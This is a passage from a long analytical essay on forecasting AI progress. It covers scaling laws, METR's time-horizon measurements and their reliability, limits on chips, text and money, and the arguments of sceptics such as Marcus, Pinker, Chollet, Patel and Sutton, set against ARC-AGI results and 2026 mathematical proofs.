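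The formula also showed that developers had been building models too large for their training text. GPT-3 was trained on 300 billion tokens, and even an infinitely large model trained on that much text would have an error of about 1.94, no better than Chinchilla's. The constants are less certain than the shape of the curve. Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues reanalysed the data in 2024 and got different constants, with which the first tenfold increase lowers the error by 0.05 instead of 0.07.

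### From prediction error to abilities

A model's average error covers every token, and most tokens have nothing to do with any given ability. Suppose one token in ten thousand is the answer to a sum, and the probability a model assigns to the right answer rises from 1% to nearly 100%. The model has learned arithmetic, but its average error has fallen by only 4.6 ÷ 10,000, or about 0.0005, which is too small a change to notice.

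Long tasks cause a different problem. A model that gets each step right 90 per cent of the time will complete a fifty-step task about once in 200 attempts. At 99 per cent per step, it will succeed about 60 per cent of the time. A steady improvement in accuracy per step therefore looks like a sudden new ability. Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues argued in 2023 that many "emergent" abilities only looked sudden for this reason, and that they became gradual once researchers gave partial credit. That explains the jumps, but it wouldn't have helped anyone in 2022 predict which jobs a model could do in 2026.

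### How METR measures the time horizon

Optimists who forecast AI abilities now rely heavily on a chart from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* quotes the AI Futures Project, the group behind "AI 2027", calling the chart "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs".

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced the 50 per cent time horizon because it is hard to tell from ordinary benchmark scores what a system can do in practice. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR pays skilled professionals, with about five years of experience on average, to attempt self-contained tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each task's length is the geometric mean of the times taken in successful attempts. AI agents then attempt each task six times, and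 reviewers check the runs for cheating. METR fits a curve to estimate an agent's chance of success at each task length. The agent's 50 per cent time horizon is the length at which that chance is one half.

The curve is logistic, so the odds of success fall by a constant factor each time the task doubles in length. Suppose an agent has a horizon of two hours and its odds halve with each doubling. Its chance of success is 33 per cent on a four-hour task, 67 per cent on a one-hour task and 80 per cent on a half-hour task. It would succeed 99 per cent of the time only on tasks that take a person about 73 seconds or less. METR does not report a horizon at 99 per cent, partly because measuring one would require many more very short tasks.

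The horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks an agent can do, though people often take it to be the time the agent can work alone. An agent usually finishes several times faster than a person would. Success also varies between tasks of the same length, so a two-hour horizon does not mean an even chance at every two-hour task. GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that length, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

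METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) put the time horizon of an early version of GPT-4 at about 3.5 minutes, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's at an hour and Claude Opus 4.5's at 5 hours and 20 minutes. The horizon of the best models had doubled about every 196 days since 2019, which METR rounds to seven months. Since 2023 it had doubled every 131 days, and since 2024 every 89 days. Claude Opus 4.6, released in early 2026, had a horizon of about 12 hours. The table shows what a 12-hour horizon would become after two years at different doubling rates, assuming a 40-hour working week.

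| Doubling time | Growth over two years | A 12-hour horizon becomes |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 11-fold | about 3 working weeks |
| 4 months | 64-fold | about 4 working months |
| 89 days | 294-fold | nearly 2 working years |

The forecast depends far more on the trend line's starting date than on most disagreements about individual models. If the length of the tasks AI can complete doubles every seven months, AI would still need a human to manage any project longer than a few weeks, but if it doubles every 89 days, AI could do a large part of a doctorate in software.

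### How far to trust the chart

By early 2026 the best models could do most of METR's tasks, which made their time horizons hard to measure. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6. David Rein of METR wrote, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it" (quoted in Understanding AI). In May METR warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

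Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, updated the measurements in November with new tasks, including some that are much longer and some that are more open-ended. The post's full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in *MIT Technology Review*, reports that some abilities are still growing exponentially but that models do worse on tasks requiring judgment. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff found none of them useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. So no single time horizon applies to all kinds of work, and the steep trends apply to tasks that a computer can mark.

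The human times are also less certain than they appear on the chart. In Time Horizon 1.1, METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks that were supposed to take eight hours or more, and had estimated the rest. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that a systematic error in the human times, as large as the differences between one person and another, would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis, because multiplying all the task times by the same factor shifts the trend line without changing its slope. With a four-month doubling time, a factor of 2.3 shifts the date at which AI reaches a given level by only about five months. The slope could still be wrong if METR gave its harder tasks to stronger people, and only METR has the data to check this.

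METR's method assumes that each doubling of the time a task takes humans makes it harder for AI by the same amount. The statistician William Fithian dropped that assumption in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), which used 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, and found that difficulty barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The best models crossed the easy stretch between GPT-4 in 2023 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in early 2025, so the horizon grew rapidly in those years partly because longer tasks were barely harder. This does not vindicate the sceptics, however, because growth did not slow afterwards. The horizon went from 1 hour to 5 hours and 20 minutes in the following nine months, doubling in less than four months.

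*How to game the METR plot* offers a less flattering explanation for the speed of progress. Only 14 tasks in the original set had the lengths that mattered for the newest models, and most were cybersecurity contests and machine-learning exercises. Companies train their models on this sort of work for commercial reasons, and getting one or two more of these tasks right would noticeably lengthen a model's horizon. This is a sound objection to reading the chart as a measure of general ability. It is weaker evidence that progress is illusory, because being good at software and cybersecurity is useful in itself. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) addresses whether test results carry over to jobs, and argues from internal company data that horizons on real work are far shorter.

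Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, combines many benchmarks into a single score. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 in November, against 169 for the previous leader, GPT-6 Astra. Scores have risen faster since late 2024, and Fable is above even that faster trend. The index has the weakness Brock complained of, because nobody can say how large an improvement five points represents. But it draws on a much wider range of tests than METR's chart and, like that chart, shows no sign of flattening.

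### Marcus's wall

In a March 2022 *Nautilus* essay called "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall", Marcus argued that scaling laws are observed regularities, like the doubling of transistors on a chip, and might stop holding. He added that they measure how well a model predicts words, not how well it understands them. Both points were correct, but deep learning was not hitting a wall. GPT-4 came out a year later and was better than GPT-3 at almost everything.

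Gary Marcus had a stronger case against relying on scaling in 2024 and 2025. In November 2024 several news organisations reported that the leading companies were getting smaller improvements than they had hoped for from their largest new models. The next month Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, told a conference that pretraining (the initial stage, in which a model learns to predict text) as we know it would end, because there is only one internet to train on. OpenAI released GPT-4.5, its largest model yet, in February 2025. Its gains were modest and its price was high, and OpenAI withdrew it from its service for programmers that July. When GPT-5 appeared in August, Marcus called it overdue, overhyped and underwhelming, and argued in the *New York Times* that scaling alone would not lead to AGI.

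Ryan Greenblatt, who expected rapid progress, also wrote in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) that several companies had trained models with far more computation than GPT-4 without any very large jumps in ability. He had thought the time horizon might reach eight hours by then, but it was nowhere near that. In the same post, however, he estimated that the horizon was doubling faster, every 135 days in 2025 compared with 185 days in 2024 and about 210 days historically.

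As far as outsiders can tell, the error kept falling roughly as the scaling laws predicted, despite the disappointment. Hoffmann's formula had always implied that ten times the computation would lower the error by less than a tenth of a point, and that the next tenfold increase would lower it by even less. But each further drop now took ten times as much computation, and users noticed it less.

### Another way to use computation

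Most of the acceleration came from training models to reason. OpenAI released the first well-known reasoning model, o1, in September 2024. In this training, the model attempts a problem many times, writing out its working each time, and a program checks the answers. The training then changes the model's parameters to make the approaches that worked more likely. This is a form of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards instead of copying examples. Models trained this way write longer chains of thought, check their own steps and abandon approaches that are not working. This training also made it worthwhile to spend more computation while a model answers.

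The Chinese company DeepSeek published an unusually clear test of the method in January 2025. It took a model that had finished pretraining and trained it further with reinforcement learning alone. The model's score on a competition for strong high-school mathematicians, with one attempt per problem, rose from 15.6 to 71 per cent. Neither its size nor its pretraining text had changed, so a forecast based only on Hoffmann's formula would have missed the whole improvement.

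Reinforcement learning works best in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answer. It is harder to apply to choosing a research direction, because nobody may know for years whether the choice was good. Some of the early gains were also easy to pay for. If reinforcement learning takes up 1 per cent of a training budget, a developer can increase spending on it a hundredfold and only double the total. Another hundredfold increase would then multiply the total by about fifty. This was a good reason to expect the unusually fast growth of 2025 to slow, but the measurements from late 2026 do not yet show a slowdown.

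Marcus was right in 2025 that pretraining alone was giving diminishing returns, but wrong if he meant that AI as a whole was about to stall. He could fairly reply that checking answers with a program is a new idea, not just more scale, which raises the separate question of what language models lack.

### Where an S-shaped curve flattens

Alexander addresses the general form of the sceptics' argument in *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, on *Astral Codex Ten*. A sigmoid is an S-shaped curve that starts out exponential and then levels off, as the total number of cases does in an epidemic. He complains that people who predict the same for AI tend to assume the levelling off is about to begin. He gives the example of official forecasters, who kept predicting that the growth of solar power would level off even though it continued at the same rate every year. His best example is a paper from early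 2026 by a team at the Wharton business school. They fitted several curves to METR's data and predicted that the horizon would flatten, but the next model released was far above their curve.

A little algebra shows why the Wharton team had such a hard task. An S-shaped curve with ceiling K, starting value H₀ and early doubling time d has the formula

H(t) = K ÷ (1 + (K/H₀ − 1) × 2^(−t/d))

While H is small compared with K, this is approximately exponential growth, H₀ × 2^(t/d). The table compares three trends in which the horizon starts at one hour and at first doubles about every four months.

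| Time | No ceiling | Ceiling of 10,000 hours | Ceiling of 100 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 8.0 hours | 8.0 hours | 7.5 hours |
| 2 years | 64 hours | 64 hours | 39 hours |
| 3 years | 512 hours | 487 hours | 84 hours |
| 4 years | 4,096 hours | 2,906 hours | 98 hours |

After two years, the trend with the low ceiling is already 39 per cent of the way to its maximum, but its horizon is still within a factor of two of the others. METR's measurement of Opus 4.6 was uncertain by much more than a factor of two, so someone with such data could not tell a ceiling of two and a half working weeks from one of five working years, or from no ceiling at all. METR says it does not fit S-shaped curves for this reason, since small changes in the early data lead to very different ceilings.

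Optimists face the same uncertainty, because data that cannot show where a curve will flatten also cannot show that it will stay steep until AI passes humans. Alexander's own example of airspeed should make them cautious. Engineers got past the limits of each technology, moving from propellers to jets and then to faster jets, until they reached about 3,500 km/h in 1976. That record still stands because governments stopped paying for faster aircraft, not because engineers reached a physical limit. Funders could stop paying for more capable AI too.

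Alexander suggests Lindy's Law as a default for people who don't trust any detailed model of AI progress. If you know nothing about a trend except that it has lasted for *a* years, the chance that it lasts at least another *t* years is *a* ÷ (*a* + *t*). He dates the current era of scaling from 2019, so *a* is seven, and the chance that it ends within two years is 1 − 7/9, or 22 per cent. The era has an even chance of lasting another seven years. In that time, a horizon of 12 hours that doubled every seven months would double twelve times, to about 25 years of full-time work.

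The answer depends heavily on what counts as the trend. Someone who thinks reasoning models began a new era in late 2024 would set *a* at about two, which gives a 50 per cent chance that the trend ends within two years. Someone who starts with the 2012 breakthroughs in image recognition would put that chance at about 12 per cent. Lindy's Law is a good answer to someone who is sure that progress is about to stop and can't say why, but it is a poor basis for a confident forecast. Alexander himself says it is better to understand the process behind the trend.

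### Chips, text and money

Computation is the best-understood part of that process. According to Our World in Data, which uses Epoch AI's database, the computation used to train notable models has grown about 4.3-fold a year since 2010. GPT-6 Astra has the highest estimate, at about 9.4 × 10²⁶ operations, about 3,000 times as many as GPT-3.

The supply of chips is not growing that fast. *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* (Emberson) estimates that the total capacity of the world's AI chips has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (You) finds that the capacity of the chips sold each quarter has grown by only about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. Bogaart and colleagues mention some evidence of a further slowdown, but it is not statistically significant and may reflect a lull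 between generations of chips. If sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year, growth in total capacity will eventually slow to about that rate.

Training runs can grow faster than the supply of chips for a while by using a larger share of it. Suppose the largest run used 5 per cent of the world's AI chips today. If runs grew 4.3-fold a year and the supply 2.5-fold, the largest run would need every chip in the world in about five and a half years. The growth in training computation must slow at some point, unless chip production speeds up again.

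Text is also running short. Pablo Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that there were about 300 trillion tokens of usable public text written by people, and that developers would use all of it between 2026 and 2032. If OpenAI had used all of Astra's computation in Chinchilla's proportions, 20 tokens per parameter, it would have needed about 56 trillion tokens. Under the same assumption, a run with about 30 times as much computation would need the full 300 trillion, and at the historical rate of growth such a run is a little over two years away. Reinforcement learning eases the shortage because the model generates its own attempts, but it helps much less in subjects where no program can mark those attempts.

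Money is the most flexible limit on these trends. Ben Cottier and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the cost of training the leading models had been growing 2.4-fold a year. At that rate, if a leading model costs $1 billion to train now, its equivalent in five years would cost about $80 billion. Companies will pay that only if they expect the models to earn it back.

On the other hand, AI of a given ability is quickly becoming cheaper to use. Stewart (2026) reports in *The Epoch Brief* that its price is falling faster than that of any other transformative technology in history. Newer chips also run agents more efficiently than their raw speed suggests. Li found in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold while its raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. These trends make it cheaper to run a model for longer on a task or to run many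 copies of it, but they do not by themselves make the best model more capable.

Slower growth in training computation would probably slow the trend without stopping it. As a rough guide, if the time horizon grew only because training computation did, a fall in computation's growth from 4.3-fold to 2.5-fold a year would lengthen the doubling time from seven months to eleven. The horizon would then grow about 4.5-fold in two years instead of elevenfold. Better training methods would make up some of the difference, and AI's own help with research might too. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) report in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that METR estimates Anthropic is already making progress about twice as fast as it used to, mostly because of AI.

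## Do language models lack something that more scale cannot supply?

Progress could stall because companies run out of money or chips, or because language models lack some part that no amount of extra size will supply. Sceptics who expect the latter usually say which part is missing. In the essay Aaronson published in June 2022, Pinker pointed out that such arguments mix the scientific question of whether people think and speak the way GPT-3 does with the engineering question of whether enlarging such models is the way to build humanlike AI. A language model might match people while working quite differently, just as an aeroplane flies without flapping its wings.

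### Children and language models

Pinker's most striking evidence on the scientific question is the amount of text that language models need. GPT-3 needed half a trillion words, which he estimates is about 10,000 years of continuous speech, while children get pretty good at language after three years. A child who hears ten million words a year has heard about 30 million by then, so GPT-3 needed nearly 17,000 times as many. The gap has grown since 2020 because developers now use far more text. Children also need company to learn language. Pinker notes that the hearing children of deaf parents do not learn to speak from radio and television, whereas GPT-3 learned from text alone.

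This is good evidence that children learn language differently from language models. The difference matters little for engineering when a company already has the text it needs, but it matters more when there is little to learn from. Nobody has written a trillion words about how one particular hospital schedules its operating theatres, yet a new administrator learns it within a few months.

Pinker's remarks on engineering have held up less well. He wrote that GPT-3 was not set up to take in or express intentions, so nobody used it to answer email or write a legal brief, except to show how well it could spoof one. People now use its successors for both. He also doubted that larger models would stop making silly mistakes, relying on Marcus and Davis, who thought that huge training sets could at best compensate for the lack of a world model.

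### World models and symbols

Marcus and Davis think language models lack a world model, a representation of how things behave that can predict the effects of an action. They think the models also lack symbolic reasoning, which applies explicit rules to symbols regardless of what they stand for, as algebra does.

Marcus demonstrated the problem with symbols in the late 1990s. He trained a small neural network to copy binary numbers, but showed it only even ones, which all end in 0. People who see such examples assume the rule is "copy", so they copy 1111 as 1111. The network gave 1110, because the part that produced the last digit had only been trained to produce 0. Modern language models can avoid this error, since they apply the same operations at every position in a text and can learn to copy whatever is there. But Marcus expected the same weakness to appear elsewhere.

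In 2020 Marcus and Davis tested GPT-3's commonsense reasoning. OpenAI did not give them access, so a colleague, Douglas Summers-Stay, ran the prompts. *Experiments testing GPT-3's ability at commonsense reasoning* lists the results of 157 tests. Summers-Stay ran all but nine of the examples at two settings, one that always gave the most probable continuation and one that allowed some randomness. In one example, someone absent-mindedly pours a teaspoon of grape juice into a glass of cranberry juice. GPT-3 continued the story by having the person drink it and die. *GPT-3, Bloviator*, their article about the tests, reported major problems in every kind of reasoning they had tried.

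They openly said that they had designed the questions to be difficult, tried them first on a game that ran on a version of GPT-3, and dropped those it answered sensibly, without recording how many. Davis described a later set, *Some more GPT-3 Experiments*, as "somewhat cherry-picked for failure", and left out about ten correct answers to variants of one story. Such lists can prove that a model makes certain mistakes, but not how often it makes them.

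In *My Bet*, Alexander described a cycle in which Marcus finds trivial tasks that a model fails, a bigger model succeeds at them, and the objectors find slightly less trivial ones. Marcus admitted to having "a shtick" in *What does it mean when an AI fails?*. GPT-4, released in March 2023, correctly answered all the questions from Marcus that Alexander had quoted.

OpenAI may have taught its models the answers to critics' published questions. *Is Open AI cooking the books on GPT-3* (2022) describes a question about Donald Trump's tweets that had once produced nonsense about the prices of corn and krill. On a later attempt it produced the same sensible sentence every time, which looks like a patch. But patches cannot explain why the models also improved at millions of questions that no critic had published. Writing new questions of the same kind would test whether the models had been taught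 the answers, as Pinker had said. He regarded the lists as probes of a scientific hypothesis, which researchers should keep refining, not as a benchmark on which Marcus and Davis had to rest their case.

A better test for a world model is to change the environment and see whether the model adapts. In 2024, Keyon Vafa and colleagues tried this with a model they had trained on New York taxi routes until its directions were nearly perfect. The map implied by those directions contained streets that do not exist. When the researchers closed one per cent of the real streets, the model's accuracy fell to 67 per cent, though a driver with a proper map would have found another route. The result shows that a model can predict well without a world model, but this model was small and had seen only lists of turns, so the result does not prove that larger ones lack a world model.

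### "The Illusion of Thinking"

In a well-known test from June 2025, Parshin Shojaee, Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple gave reasoning models four puzzles whose size they could increase one step at a time. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. A stack of *n* disks takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so the minimum is 255 moves for 8 disks and 1,023 for 10. The team ran each puzzle 25 times at each size, checked every move with a simulator, and compared the reasoning models with versions that answered without a long chain of thought.

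On easy puzzles the plain versions did about as well as the reasoning models or better, and on harder ones the reasoning models were ahead. Beyond a certain puzzle size both failed completely. Near that size the reasoning models also began to write shorter chains of thought, although they were well below their length limit. Even giving a model the correct procedure for the Tower of Hanoi barely helped. Marcus asked in a headline whether this was a knockout blow for language models, and pointed out that an AI program had solved the puzzle in 1957.

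Alex Lawsen published a reply called "The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking", partly as a joke and with Claude as co-author. It made two good points. First, Apple had marked the models wrong for not solving river-crossing puzzles that have no solution, those with six or more pairs of travellers and a boat for three. Second, the longest Hanoi solutions did not fit within the 64,000-token limit, since 13 disks need about 82,000 tokens at ten tokens a move. When Lawsen asked for a short program that would print the solution to a 15-disk puzzle, the models wrote one.

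However, the space limit cannot explain failures at 10 disks, where the solution needs only about 10,000 tokens. A simpler explanation is that small errors add up. If a model gets each move right 99.9 per cent of the time, it will finish 8 disks on 77 per cent of attempts, 10 disks on 36 per cent and 12 disks on under 2 per cent. Most people with a pencil would do no better. But, as Marcus complained, the procedure is mechanical, and a system that really followed it would not get worse as the solution got longer.

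Two later experiments make the result look less fundamental. Iñaki Dellibarda Varela and colleagues found that models easily solved river-crossing puzzles with more than a hundred pairs when a solution existed, but still failed at around eight disks in the Tower of Hanoi. In November 2025, Elliot Meyerson and colleagues solved the 20-disk puzzle, making all 1,048,575 moves without an error. They asked a fairly small language model for one move at a time and had several copies vote on each. So the models of 2025 had trouble carrying out long procedures on their own, but a short ordinary program around them was enough to fix it. Whether this supports or undermines Marcus's position depends on whether the program is considered part of the AI.

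### Chollet and the efficient learning of new skills

Chollet's objection is that good performance may only show how much a system has practised. In "On the Measure of Intelligence" (2019) he turned his definition of intelligence, as efficiency in acquiring new skills, into a formula. Leaving out some detail, it is:

intelligence = average over tasks of (value of the skill × difficulty of generalising) ÷ (prior knowledge + experience)

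Two systems that play a game equally well can therefore differ greatly in intelligence, if one learned it in an afternoon and the other needed a million games.

Chollet told Patel in a 2024 interview that general intelligence is not a very large collection of skills, because the world keeps changing and nobody can train for everything in advance. He accepted that memorisation might automate many jobs. Patel complained that Chollet described the same ability as skill in a person but as memorisation in a model. As a counterexample, Patel cited a Gemini model that had learned to translate Kalamang, a language with fewer than 200 speakers. Chollet answered that a model capable of that should solve his own puzzles easily, and at the time none did.

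In the first two versions of the ARC-AGI puzzles, each task shows a few pairs of small coloured grids. The solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), two people who tried the private tasks of the first version scored 97 and 98 per cent. Four years of scaling raised language models' scores from zero for GPT-3 in 2020 to only 5 per cent for GPT-4o in 2024. ARC Prize (2024) reported that the best entry in that year's contest, which used much smaller systems, reached 55.5 per cent.

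In December 2024 OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 75.7 per cent on the puzzles, and 87.5 per cent with 172 times as much computation. Willison (2024) quotes Chollet's reaction, that "all intuition about AI capabilities will need to get updated for o3". OpenAI had trained o3 on the public practice tasks, as the rules allowed. Chollet was right that larger models alone would not solve the puzzles. In March 2026, models that answered without reasoning still did badly on the first version. But reasoning had arrived six months after the interview, and it worked when added to a language model.

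The models again scored near the bottom of the scale on the second version, from March 2025. *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark* gives 60 per cent as the average for members of the public. The table combines these early scores with the latest ones from ARC Prize's *Results*.

| Version | Early score | Best score by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 (2019) | 0% (GPT-3, 2020) | 98.5% |
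| ARC-AGI-2 (March 2025) | 3% (o3, April 2025) | 95.8% |
| ARC-AGI-3 (March 2026) | 0.26% (best at launch) | 100% |

Chollet suspects that some of the progress on the second version came from practice. The forum thread *Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) News and Discussions* quotes him telling *Fast Company* that the companies had resorted to "preemptive brute forcing", or trying to guess every possible task in advance.

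The third version is harder to prepare for. ARC Prize (2026) describes hundreds of handmade games, each played on a 64 by 64 grid of coloured squares. The player gets no instructions or stated goal and has to find out by experiment what the actions do and what counts as winning. The score depends on how many actions the player takes compared with people who are also new to the game. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports scores of 0.43 per cent for GPT-5.5 and 0.18 per cent for Opus 4.7. By September, GPT-6 Astra had reached 99.9 per cent.

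That figure depends on the harness, the software that passes the game to the model and controls what the model can remember. In the standard harness, the model keeps only the notes it writes. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 62.7 per cent in this harness and 99.9 per cent with OpenAI's own settings, which preserve its hidden reasoning between moves and condense long histories. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports corresponding scores of 70.3 and 100 per cent for its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. Claude Fable 5.2 has the best result in the standard harness, at 81.2 per cent.

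Astra also learned quickly. With OpenAI's settings, it needed fewer actions than the median person on 96 per cent of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize, which had tested roughly 500 members of the public, had expected this kind of efficiency to keep distinguishing people from machines. Astra's performance is the best evidence so far against the claim that language models can only repeat what they have practised.

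It does not quite satisfy Chollet's definition, because the score counts only experience within the game. His formula also divides by everything the system knew beforehand, which for Astra includes more text than anyone could read in thousands of lifetimes. A fair comparison would also have to count what people gain from childhood and evolution, and nobody knows how to put those on the same scale. All this text may not be essential, though. Faisal mentions a model with only 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, that scored 35.69 per cent on the second version, while GPT-3, which was about 2,300 times larger, could not do the first.

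The games are also relevant to Marcus's argument. Astra took notes in an algebra-like notation it had invented, with entries such as "retract10 to2; shorten8 to1" for a planned sequence of moves. Zeng, Wang and colleagues, in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, went further and had models write each game's rules as a program, test it against what had happened so far, and use it to plan. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13 per cent on the public games without this setup and 95 per cent with it, although the team reran the games that had gone badly and kept the better score. Explicit symbols and a world model evidently help a great deal, as Marcus always said, though he did not expect a language model to write them.

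Symbolic methods achieve much less on their own. Case and Danger's *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* describes a system with no neural network. It scored 13.33 per cent on the public tasks of ARC-AGI-2, for a few thousandths of a cent per task. Combined with the neural system that won the 2025 contest, it scored 31.53 per cent on the contest's leaderboard, still far below the leading language models.

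### Learning on the job

Patel, who had defended scaling against Chollet, published a doubt of his own in June 2025. He had spent about a hundred hours trying to get language models to help with his podcast, on jobs such as rewriting transcripts and choosing clips. They did these at about five out of ten and didn't improve. A human assistant who starts at that level notices what the boss changes and is much better after six months. A model starts afresh with each session because its parameters do not change while it works. Patel compared this to a saxophone teacher who lets a student play once, sends them away, and gives the next student written notes on what went wrong, so that no student ever learns to play.

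The usual reply is that written notes work better than Patel thinks. Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, describes agents that learn unfamiliar games using only their context (the text they can currently see) and files they write for themselves. They record confirmed rules, hypotheses they have ruled out and scripts they can reuse. Although their parameters never change during a game, they scored 75.56 on the public leaderboard of ARC-AGI-3. They ran an open model on a single graphics card for nine hours.

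Nine hours of games with fixed rules is very different from six months in an office, though, and much of what an employee learns is hard to write down. Developers could instead let the model's parameters change as it works. Each customer would then need a separate copy of the model, which would lose what it had learned whenever the developer released a new version. Training on new material can also damage old skills. These problems are serious, but they may be more practical than fundamental.

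Testing Patel's objection directly would take months, because short benchmarks cannot settle it, however hard they are. Researchers could give a model and several new employees the same job for six months, with the same feedback, and count how often each repeats a mistake that someone has already corrected. They should also test a fresh copy of the model that receives only the first copy's notes. If the fresh copy did as well as the original, and both kept up with the employees, the objection would no longer hold.

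### Imitation and experience

Richard Sutton, who shared the 2024 Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, made a more basic objection on Patel's podcast in September 2025. He argued that a language model learns what a person would say rather than what will happen. In his view, when the model predicts the next word wrongly, it learns about the writer from the correction, but not about the world. It also has no goal outside the text, and without a goal no action is better than another. Animals learn by acting and seeing the result, and Sutton wants to build AI that does this throughout its life.

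Sutton's criticism is awkward for optimists because they like to quote his 2019 essay, "The Bitter Lesson". The essay argues that general methods which exploit more computation have always beaten methods built on human knowledge, and optimists see language models as the latest proof. Sutton suspects that language models will turn out to be another case of relying on human knowledge, because they learn from human text, and that systems which learn from experience will overtake them.

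His best precedent is Go. DeepMind's AlphaGo first learned by imitating human experts, and it beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. AlphaGo Zero started with only the rules and learned by playing against itself. After three days, it won all 100 games against the version that had beaten Lee.

But Go has exact rules and a definite winner, and a computer can play millions of games overnight. A program that began by writing random symbols would practically never produce a proof, so there would be nothing to reward. Imitation trains a model until some of its attempts succeed, and reinforcement learning can then improve it further, as it did in the DeepSeek experiment. Sutton's description therefore fits GPT-3 much better than the models of 2026. A commenter on *Foom and doom 1*, an essay about brain-like AI, adds that practically any new method could be combined with imitation rather than replace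 it.

The remaining part of the argument concerns work where results come slowly and no program can grade them, such as running a shop. A test could train two copies of a model with the same amount of computation, one on more human text about running shops and the other by having it run simulated and then real shops. Sutton's view implies that the second copy would do much better at running a shop in a town that neither had seen.

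### The mathematics of 2026

In *GPT-3, Bloviator*, Marcus and Davis wrote that GPT-3 learned only correlations between words. The linguist Emily Bender and colleagues expressed a similar idea in 2021 with the phrase "stochastic parrots". If the idea is that a model can only rearrange pieces of its training text, the mathematics of 2026 refutes it, because no text contained a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which mathematicians had been trying to prove since 1859. A proof also cannot succeed by sounding plausible, since one false step invalidates it.

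The model probably did recombine known techniques, as a sceptic could still object, but human mathematicians do the same, so the objection in this form no longer describes a weakness. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* also reports a score of 98 per cent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level problems, so the success is not confined to one theorem.

It is less clear how much the machines did alone. People contributed to both the Riemann and the Navier–Stokes proofs, and a sceptic can reasonably ask who decided which approaches to drop. The famous results are also the successes from a much larger number of attempts. Astra was the only model to solve any of the 68 problems in one benchmark. It solved two, each for under $250, and repeated attempts brought the total to five, at a cost of more than $220,000.

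The proofs count against Marcus's claim that language models cannot reason abstractly, but much less against Patel or Sutton. A mathematician can state a problem completely in a page or two, and a proof is right or wrong whoever reads it, whereas a hospital administrator has neither advantage. The proofs also don't show that language models explain how people learn, because a model that needs trillions of words to learn mathematics is still a poor theory of how Bernhard Riemann learned it. The ARC games are better evidence than any theorem of how models handle unfamiliar settings, but ARC Prize itself notes that the games have fixed mechanics and closed-ended goals, unlike most of life.

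### How long would a new idea take?

In *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (May 2026), Alexander argues that the dispute matters less than many people think, because AGI may not be far off even if the sceptics are right that it needs a new paradigm, a change in method as large as the transformer, the 2017 network design behind language models. He estimates the wait with Lindy's Law, which he also applies to trend lines. The transformer was nine years old, so by this rule there was an even chance of something equally important within nine years and a one-in-four chance within three. For an advance as large as modern deep learning, which he dates to 2010, the figures are sixteen years and about five. Those dates are not much later than the ones that believers in language models give.

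He adds that companies have had little reason to look for alternatives while scaling still works. If scaling stopped working, they would try existing proposals, and they have the chips to scale up whichever one succeeded. Most of the five years between the transformer and ChatGPT went into scaling up, which nobody would have to repeat.

This is a good answer to people who assume that needing a new paradigm means AGI won't arrive in their lifetime, but the numbers depend on how fundamental the missing idea is. Neural networks date from the 1950s, and if AGI needed something as different as they were, the chance of finding it would take more than twenty years to reach one in four. Alexander thinks AGI is unlikely to need such a large change, since the brain is itself a neural network. He also assumes that the next big idea will be the missing one, but reasoning models were a big idea and did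 not help with Patel's problem. And if the missing part is learning over many months, a company needs many months to find out whether a proposal works, however many chips it owns.

### Who has moved the goalposts?

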